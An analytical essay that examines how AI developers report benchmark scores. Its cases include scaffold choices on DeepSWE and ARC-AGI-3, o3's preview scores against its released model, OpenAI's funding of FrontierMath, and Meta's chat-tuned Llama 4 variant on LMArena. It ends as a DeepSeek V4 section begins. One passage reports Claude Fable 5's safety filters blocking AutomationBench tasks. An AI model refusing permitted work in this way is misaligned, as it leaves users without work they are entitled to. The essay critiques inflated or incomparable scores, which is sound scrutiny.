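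Some readers of Google's own table had already doubted that Gemini was better than GPT-4. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a post on a Hugging Face forum, patrickvonplaten compared the models on four benchmarks with comparable set-ups and concluded that Gemini was "not really" better. It was ahead by 0.3 points on MATH and 0.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, but behind on five-shot MMLU and on the common-sense test HellaSwag.

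### Lambert's criticism of both companies

Lambert criticized both announcements in Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*. Microsoft had compared GPT-4 using its own method, Medprompt, with Gemini using Google's. It had no access to Gemini, so it could not know how the model would score with Medprompt. Without a fair comparison, Lambert wrote, "the numbers are marketing, not science". He made the same complaint about Google, whose launch chart compared the models using a special technique that outsiders couldn't check.

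The criticism of Microsoft is hard to rebut. Outsiders couldn't check its score either, because Medprompt+ needed probabilities that OpenAI had not yet made public. But the criticism of Google goes a little too far, because Google ran the routed method on GPT-4 and published the result, though it left that result out of the chart.

Lambert also described Gemini's score as coming from "32-shot learning", but the 32 in Google's label, CoT@32, is the number of sampled answers, not solved examples. Since a specialist misread the label, a footnote about "different prompting techniques" is unlikely to help many other readers.

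He blamed incentives, since a chart showing a new model beating OpenAI's could raise Google's share price. He said the episode made him trust OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores more, because he thought the two companies were too busy building models to compete over each other's announcements. But the next year, OpenAI mixed prompting methods on MMLU in the same way in its launch table for GPT-4o.

### After Medprompt

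Developers soon built much of this extra reasoning into the models. Less than a year after Medprompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 96% on MedQA without elaborate prompts, according to Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*. This gives some support to the view that elaborate prompts can reveal abilities ordinary users will get later. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that o1-preview was close to saturating many medical benchmarks, which left little room to separate models on those tests. GPT-4o with Medprompt remained a cheaper alternative, according to the same paper.

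## The launch tables of autumn 2026: one benchmark name, different test conditions

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each launched a model and published its score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. The scores ranged from 67.4% to 75.4%. Each developer compared its result with rivals' scores, often copied from leaderboards or other companies' announcements. On another benchmark in the launch tables, one developer listed Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and another listed it at 50.3%.

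### What the scaffold controls

On an exam such as MMLU, a model answers a prompt and stops, but a model working as an agent takes many steps. In a programming task, it might output a request to open a file. The scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the next prompt. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The model's weights don't change between steps, so its only record of earlier steps is what the scaffold puts in the prompt.

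According to Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, the scaffold sets:

- the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions
- the tools, and how the model calls them
- what happens to old messages when the conversation gets too long
- the limits on time and on tokens
- when to retry, and whether a timeout or a crash counts as a failure

These choices now matter about as much as the solved examples did for GPT-3. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. Faulty tasks can't explain these differences, because both scaffolds were run on the same tasks. In an earlier case that Marie cites, the researchers behind the SWE-agent scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

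Even the interface through which the scaffold reaches the model can affect the score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, according to Epoch AI. On tau-bench, a test in which a second model simulates the user, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one.

### Who measured the four DeepSWE scores

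Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, runs a public leaderboard with one set of rules. Every model uses the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts all the tasks four times. Epoch AI notes that timeouts count as failures, while errors by the company hosting the model don't count. Developers can follow these rules in their own tests, but they aren't required to.

| New model | DeepSWE score | Where it came from |
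|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's system card, its technical report on the model |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Google's launch table; Datacurve's leaderboard had 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's own test, using the effort setting that scored best |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's own test at maximum effort; not on the leaderboard |

Meta's score seems to be the best documented. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta used mini-SWE-agent, as Datacurve does, and took its rivals' scores from the leaderboard. Tenten first described 75.4% as a leaderboard result, then corrected the article to note that Muse Spark was not on the leaderboard on September 4 and that Meta had not yet released the maximum-effort setting it used.

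Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* gives 74.0% for Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard showed 74% and 73%, so Meta seems to have copied the rounded numbers and added a decimal place. Vellum, a software company that reproduced Google's table, lists 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which rounds to 73%.

Google and Meta both disclosed where their rivals' scores came from. Google took DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, scores for some other tests from other leaderboards, and most of the rest from the rival developers' own reports. For an earlier model, it had also taken most rival scores from such reports, according to its *Model Evaluation*. For its first Muse Spark, Meta compared each rival's own score with Meta's measurement and used the one more favourable to the rival, as its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* explains. This rule partly makes up for the extra care a developer takes when testing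 its own model.

OpenAI disclosed less, so Marie looked for repeated numbers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, OpenAI's launch table had the same four scores as Anthropic's: 55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3. The last score is for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own earlier model. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI repeated Anthropic's scores of 65.0, 63.8 and 63.6 for three Claude models.

Marie takes this as strong evidence that OpenAI imported the scores. Two companies would be unlikely to get the same four values, to a tenth of a point, from separate tests. But both could have taken the Terminal-Bench scores from its official leaderboard, as Google did, so the match doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic. The copied numbers also didn't always help OpenAI, since Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, well below all three Claude models.

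The numbers in OpenAI's table also changed. Vellum reproduced a version with 57.7% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 42.0% for Claude Fable 5. Another version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 57.9% and 44.5%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found five altered figures. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anyone who copied the table on launch day could have copied a number that OpenAI later dropped.

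When several developers list the same older model on DeepSWE, their figures agree closely. Opus 5 has 73.7% or 74.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol has 72.7% or 73.0%. The figures would also agree if they mostly came from one leaderboard, so this is little evidence that the developers' own test set-ups were similar. Anthropic's set-up is the least clear. LLM Reference describes the company's later DeepSWE run, from November, as an average of five attempts in a scaffold that Anthropic didn't name.

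Even if the set-ups were identical, chance could account for some of the differences in score. At a score of 74% on 113 tasks, the standard error is 4.1 points. By the rule of thumb for models that answer the same questions, the margin of error on a difference between two scores is about 8 points, though repeated attempts reduce it somewhat. The top three models are within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks, so the scores don't show which is best. Muse Spark's 8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is close to the margin of error, and the unknown differences in set-up add further uncertainty.

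Datacurve publishes an uncertainty range with each score, but the launch tables left these ranges out. In June, Fable 5 scored 70%, plus or minus 4 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 67%, plus or minus 6 points, according to a copy of the leaderboard in theanonymousone's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026). Epoch AI describes these ranges as variation between runs, so they probably don't include the uncertainty that comes from which tasks are in the test.

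DeepSWE shows that Muse Spark improved. The previous version scored 55.0%, and chance can't plausibly explain a gain of 20 points. But Meta ran the old model at a lower effort setting, so some of the gain may come from letting the new one work longer.

### One model, several scores

Claude Opus 5 was already a few weeks old in September, which makes it useful for comparing the tables. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, it has these scores:

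| Benchmark | Opus 5 | Published by | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | Anthropic, then Google | Modified tasks and grading |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 70.2% | OpenAI | Official settings, offline tasks only, partial credit |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 68.3% | Meta | Partial credit |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 31.4% | Meta | Credit only for complete tasks |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Not explained beside the score |
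| AutomationBench | 50.3% | Meta | Not explained beside the score |

The OSWorld scores probably conflict because the test conditions differed. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading, and OpenAI used results under the official settings instead. OSWorld's creators had run the Claude models themselves on the offline tasks. Google, by contrast, copied the 75.4% score directly from Anthropic, according to Marie.

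OpenAI's choice put Astra ahead of Opus 5 in its table, at 72.6% to 70.2%. Anthropic had published a higher score for Opus 5, 75.4%, but OpenAI was right not to use it, because nobody had tested Astra on Anthropic's modified tasks.

The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. In Meta's table, Opus 5 leads Muse Spark 1.3 by 68.3% to 66.9% with partial credit. When only complete tasks count, Muse Spark leads by 32.0% to 31.4%. Both gaps are small, but the stricter rule alone cuts each model's score by more than half.

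The AutomationBench conflict is harder to explain. Meta reports higher scores than Anthropic for both of the rivals it tested. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta reports 46.7% and Anthropic reports 19.6%. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, scaffold, tools, budgets or scoring. Partial credit could produce a gap of this size, as it did on OSWorld, but there is no direct evidence that Meta used it.

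Whatever the cause, Meta wasn't making its rivals look worse. It gave Opus 5 nearly twice the score that Anthropic had, and its own Muse Spark came second, at 49.6%. But Meta's scores clearly can't be compared with those in OpenAI's table, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%, less than half of what Meta reported for it. Putting Muse Spark's 49.6% beside Astra's 41.4% from OpenAI's table therefore doesn't show that Meta had the better model for business tasks.

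Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. On AutomationBench, Claude Fable 5 got zero for every task where its safety filters stepped in, according to Vellum. It scored 17.1%, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 31.4%. Part of that improvement may come from fewer interruptions by the filters. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI instead used Opus 5's answers where Fable 5.1's provider refused. Neither rule is wrong, because a customer whose request is blocked gets nothing unless the product passes the request on to another model.

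OpenAI's announcement combines all of these practices. Some Claude scores come from Anthropic, some from a benchmark's creators, and some from OpenAI's own tests. On BenchCAD, a design benchmark, the Claude scores reflect three modifications by Anthropic. On the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions, including one to avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise these instructions for the test and that they resemble those in Codex, its coding product. Astra still scored slightly below Fable 5 on both versions of FrontierCode.

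OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model, but the announcement also includes the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Astra scored 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Opus 5 at 63.1. Independent evaluators can also change a test. The AutomationBench variant that Artificial Analysis later added to its index has 657 tasks and gives no credit if the model breaks a safety rule.

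### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

The ARC-AGI-3 results show most clearly how much a scaffold can affect a score, because the organisers tested the same model with and without one. The ARC Prize foundation launched the benchmark on March 25, 2026. It consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models at launch scored under 1%.

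The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model loses points if it needs many more actions than the baseline. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's standard scaffold was deliberately plain, giving models no tools and letting them carry forward only the notes they chose to write. Its rules changed slightly over time, so even scores from this scaffold are not perfectly comparable across months. By the time Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, ARC Prize had rewritten the default prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry information forward, according to posts copied in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. That run cost more than $10,000,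 and ARC Prize planned to limit spending on each game.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at its "high" effort setting (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

OpenAI thought the standard scaffold was hiding what its model could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems:

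1. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step.
2. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost track of what it had tried.

OpenAI kept the reasoning between steps and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, a technique called compaction. It uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used one sixth as many output tokens.

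The Decoder reported that this beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from ARC Prize's semi-private games. Those seem to be harder than the public ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same scaffold. If the new settings had raised the semi-private score in the same proportion, it would have reached about 22%. An OpenAI employee later guessed about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore probably wouldn't have beaten Opus 5 on the same games, even with a scaffold that suited it better.

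### Astra's two scores

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both scaffolds. It calls the second one the Provider Adapter, because it uses the memory features the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at each level of reasoning effort (costs here are to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
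|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The effort setting changes Astra's score by up to 45 points with the standard scaffold, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning at each step can apparently make up for some of the memory Astra loses with the standard scaffold, but its score stays lower than with the Provider Adapter at every effort level. The test also cost less to run with the Provider Adapter at every level. The Provider Adapter added at least 36 points to the score of one of the strongest models available, although Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

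OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and the other two from the standard scaffold. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had run with different settings, but in the table Astra appeared to gain 92 points over GPT-5.6 Sol in one generation. The gain is 55 points when both models use the standard scaffold. It would be about 70 with OpenAI's settings for both, if the employee's guess for GPT-5.6 Sol is right.

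That employee, Ted Sanders, co-wrote OpenAI's post about the two settings. Sanders answered critics in a Hacker News discussion on launch day (kibae, in *GPT-6 Astra*), accepting that the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol was not like for like and putting the improvement at "more like 30% -> 99% than 8% -> 99%". Sanders also said that OpenAI did not have the missing score and had not tuned the scaffold to the test.

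This is a fair defence of the 99.9%, but not of the row in the table. OpenAI could have used Astra's 62.7% for a direct comparison with both older models, and Astra would still have been far ahead. At the "high" setting, the only one ARC Prize tested for Opus 5, Astra's lead would have been 25 points instead of 70.

The comparison with Opus 5 is also incomplete because the Opus 5 score in OpenAI's table was obtained without a similar advantage. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, later reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its software. That result is not a verified score on the semi-private games, and Strands had a product to promote. Still, it casts doubt on whether the gap between 30.2% and 99.9% was mainly due to a difference between the models.

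### The November ranking depends on the scaffold

By November, several models were at or close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, the same as the Provider Adapter result, so the listed scores probably come from the same kind of set-up.

Two of these models rank in the opposite order with the standard scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

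| Model | Standard scaffold | Developer's memory features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% | 19 points |

Fable's 9-point lead with the standard scaffold may be real, but these averages aren't enough to confirm it. The semi-private test had 55 games when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8. If each game were scored as a pass or a fail, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, though partial credit makes the true margin smaller. The 2-point gap in the other column is too small to rank the models, and the benchmark is saturated on that version.

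The 70.3% and 79% measure how well the models play when they must keep their own notes through the same minimal interface, while the 100% and 97.7% measure how well they play with the memory features their developers built for them. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of a model with tools, since its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

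ARC Prize does not consider any of this proof of artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

### Should every model use the same scaffold?

The argument for a common scaffold is that it leaves the model as the main difference between two scores. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually good enough for comparing models. A developer that builds its own can keep adjusting it until the score goes up, which is another way of tuning toward a benchmark. ARC Prize adds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve its games through the plain interface.

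OpenAI objects that a common scaffold isn't neutral. The company trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning tests them under conditions that are rare in its products. The table above fits this argument, since both OpenAI models lost more than Fable 5.2 did. But Fable may have lost less because it writes better notes, a skill the standard scaffold is meant to test. Fable's 79% also shows that a high score is possible with the plain interface.

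Using the developer's own scaffold is easiest to justify when customers get the same one. A programmer who pays for Codex gets retained reasoning and compaction, so 99.9% is closer to that programmer's experience than 62.7%. A scaffold built around one benchmark, like the hand-made one that Lambert cites from ARC-AGI-3, is harder to justify. OpenAI's two settings are acceptable in this respect because they are general features. However, they make the test less transparent, because ARC Prize can read the notes in the standard scaffold but not the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

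ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two scaffolds. In its July reply to OpenAI, quoted by The Decoder, it had already accepted custom settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The cost belongs beside the score because a scaffold can raise accuracy by running longer. On the June DeepSWE leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5, well within the published uncertainty, but cost $21.63 per task against $7.23. Google based its September launch on this kind of comparison. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims that the smaller model beats most larger ones on DeepSWE "at a fraction of the cost". The model's 1-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to support "beats", but matching a much more expensive model would be reason enough for many customers to choose it.

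## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: scores from versions the public did not get

A developer can announce a score for one version of a model and release another. OpenAI did this with o3, a reasoning model it previewed in December 2024 and released in April 2025, and Meta did it with Llama 4 Maverick, also in April 2025. In outside tests, the released o3 scored about 10% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with the advertised score of about 25%. The released Maverick ranked 32nd on a leaderboard where users vote, compared with second place for the version Meta advertised.

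### The compute behind the o3 preview

OpenAI presented o3 in a video stream on December 20, 2024. Willison, a software developer who blogged the stream live, noted that OpenAI was offering the model only to researchers who wanted to help test its safety. The public could not use o3 until almost four months after the scores came out.

OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which most rivals scored around 2%. On ARC-AGI-1, where a solver has to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, GPT-4o had scored 5%. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

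ARC Prize ran the second test itself, on 100 private tasks and 400 public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the number of samples per task and the tokens used. The costs below apply the price of $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize adopted later:

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
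| 100 private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $8,880 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

On the private tasks, the expensive run gave the model about 170 times as many attempts, which added 12 points. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the model didn't think for longer per attempt. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on the 12-point gain is about 8 points, so the gain is probably real, and the public tasks show a similar one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle.

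The listed costs have changed several times because o3 had no price in December 2024. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted $6,677 for the third run in the table. ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772, ten times as much, apparently because ARC Prize switched in March 2025 to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. It later adopted the price of $80 per million tokens but seems not to have updated this row, since 111 million tokens would cost $8,880 at that price.

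ARC Prize's public leaderboard limited each run to $10,000. The 75.7% result qualified at the December price. At the March price, the same run would have cost about $20,000, which is over the limit. At the current price, it qualifies again.

OpenAI had also trained the preview model on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. ARC Prize publishes these practice puzzles for people to use, and they are separate from the 100 private tasks. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had raised the score.

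### What the released model scored

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and confirmed to ARC Prize that it was not the model from December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 private tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against quoting the figure because the model tended to return answers to easier tasks first.

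On April 18, Epoch AI, which makes FrontierMath, published its own score for the released o3, which was about 10% according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

| Benchmark | December preview | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private tasks | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% (low) and 53% (medium) |
| FrontierMath | more than 25% | about 10% |

### Why o3's scores fell

On ARC-AGI-1 the questions can't be the cause, because ARC Prize used the same private set both times. It lists five differences between the two models:

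- The released o3 is a different model.
- It can also read images.
- It has less computation available when it answers.
- OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC puzzles.
- OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products.

Computation probably accounts for a good part of the drop. The released model gained 12 points between low and medium effort, while its cost per task about doubled (ARC Prize gives this cost only for the harder ARC-AGI-2). The preview needed 170 times as many attempts for the same gain, so extra computation seems to help most at the lower end. Missing answers account for a little more of the drop, because at medium effort o3 returned only 93 of 100 answers and ARC Prize marked the missing seven wrong.

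Epoch AI's *o3-pro* lists a later, higher score of 61% for the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1. That is still about 15 points below the cheaper preview run, and the published results don't show how much of the gap comes from the different model, the ARC practice or the six attempts.

The FrontierMath question set did change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. It lists a more powerful internal scaffold at OpenAI and more computation as other possible causes of the difference in scores, and adds that Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test.

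The new questions can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 180 problems were in the larger set of 290, those 45 answers would give 15.5%, even if o3 failed every added problem. Epoch AI did take ten problems out of the private set to publish them as samples. If o3 had solved all ten and failed every added problem, 35 correct answers would remain, or 12%, which is still above 10%.

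The set-up is a more likely cause. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's result for the released o3 is therefore close to the lower score OpenAI had already published, though the press and most readers remembered the higher one.

o3-mini had the same kind of gap. OpenAI reported 32%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, and Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer had read the reasoning from the high-scoring run, which was extremely long and included an internal dialogue that caught many of the model's own errors. Glazer didn't know what produced the higher scores, but was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get them.

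Epoch AI's settings may have lowered o3's score. In November 2025 it raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly reaching the old one. The limit in April 2025 was therefore about 100,000 tokens, less than the preview used in two attempts at a single ARC puzzle. The released o3 might have scored above 10% with a higher limit, though 25% was too high an estimate of what a customer would get.

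### Who owned FrontierMath

Another problem with the December score was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which most people learned only when it announced the record. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, many of them without knowing who was paying.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. OpenAI would get those problems without the solutions. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for that permission before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and got it shortly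 before the o3 announcement.

Epoch AI accepted much of the blame. It admitted that it had not systematically told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, although its contract allowed it to. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. The title quotes Gary Marcus, a well-known AGI sceptic, who accused OpenAI of staging the presentation to look closer to AGI than it was.

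OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when Fortune published its article. Elsewhere, OpenAI staff denied that the company had trained o3 on FrontierMath or on data aimed at it, and said that FrontierMath had not guided the development of o1 or o3. The second denial matters as much as the first, because a developer can use a test to pick its best checkpoint without training on it.

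In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that the 50 held-out problems were a poor remedy because OpenAI would still own and read the questions. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is reasonable, because a company that has a question can pay a mathematician to solve it or write practice problems like it. Withholding the solutions still makes cheating more expensive and harder to do by accident.

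The later results give little sign that OpenAI gained from its access. If it had trained the released o3 on the solutions, a score of about 10% would be surprisingly low. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares a newer OpenAI model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the rest:

| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
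| Tiers 1–3 (the main set) | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. But there are so few held-out problems that even a 10-point advantage on the main set could go undetected. These results are not direct evidence about the December model, which Epoch AI never tested. Because of the dispute, Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and access beside the scores, including those for the version it corrected in 2026.

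### Llama 4 Maverick's second place

Meta's case involved a different kind of test. On LMArena, a public website, a user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, then

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. There is no answer key, so the rating measures what voters like.

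Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, as a model that anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put Maverick second overall. It attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which it described in a note on one chart as optimised for conversation. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard about a week later, behind models that were many months old.

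Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was tuned for chat and also did well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, separately denied a rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Leaked questions aren't needed to explain the LMArena result, since users write new ones all the time.

LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected, and that Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was customised to please voters. It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for people to inspect. The model tended to write long, cheerful answers with many emojis, and LMArena's early analysis found that style and tone had mattered a lot. LMArena changed its policies to stress fair and reproducible evaluation.

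Meta had disclosed the difference, as OpenAI had disclosed its lower FrontierMath score, but the disclosure did little to help a developer choosing a model to download. Although an experimental version can show what further tuning might achieve, its score can't justify a ranking for a product that lacks that tuning.

### Testing many versions and keeping the best

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. LMArena let developers test unreleased models privately, and the paper counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before Llama 4. A developer could look at all the ratings, release the best variant and never mention the others. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model and got different ratings, which shows that each rating depends partly on luck.

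Suppose a developer submits several variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1300, and that luck gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest rating will on average be too high:

| Variants tested | Expected highest rating | Excess due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1300 | 0 |
| 3 | 1313 | 13 |
| 10 | 1323 | 23 |
| 27 | 1330 | 30 |

With 27 variants, the developer gains 30 points without improving anything. A true lead of 30 points would win only 54% of votes, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

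Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain in score from picking the best one is genuine, as with the prompts in the GPT-3 example. Here, a genuine gain means only that voters prefer that variant.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain Maverick's fall of 30 places. The experimental and released versions were different models, and Meta had tuned only the experimental one for conversation. Private testing may have helped Meta find a style that voters liked, but Meta's larger fault was advertising one model's rating while releasing another.

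LMArena rejected much of the paper. It replied that every developer could submit models for testing, so it was not unfair if one company submitted more than its rivals. It also said that it published only the rating of the model a developer released, and that this stopped developers from quoting their best test result. It saw no sense in listing scores for models the public couldn't use.

The first argument is weak because a large company can afford to build 27 variants and a university group usually can't. The second would have ruled out Maverick's 1417 if LMArena had enforced it. Even when a developer releases the exact variant it tested, its rating stays inflated by luck unless LMArena starts again with new votes. Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on LMArena, but that doesn't change the arithmetic of picking the highest score.

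### Did the corrections reach readers?

Some coverage of the o3 preview included caveats. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* put the higher of the two private-task scores in its headline, but also reported warnings from François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, that the benchmark was close to saturation and that o3 might score under 30% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at low and medium effort in ARC Prize's April tests, and 7% in the figures that Epoch AI lists.

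The Decoder covered the funding dispute and later reported that the released o3 scored well below the preview on ARC-AGI-1. In TechRepublic, Crouse told readers that both the model and the test might have changed since December, and advised them to check version numbers. On the day OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize put a notice at the top of its original post saying that the 87.5% score came from a different model from the one released.

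The correction came faster for Maverick than for o3, because anyone could download the released Maverick model and compare it with the answers on LMArena. TechCrunch reported the mismatch within a day or so and the released model's 32nd-place ranking within a week. Outsiders had to wait almost four months to run o3.

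## DeepSeek V4: from rumour and false leak to independent test

In early 2026, a claim spread online that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model that nobody outside the company could yet run, had scored 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which would have been a record. The screenshot behind the claim was almost certainly fake. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it reported 80.6%, and the US government's AI testing centre then measured 74%.

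### From a news report to a number

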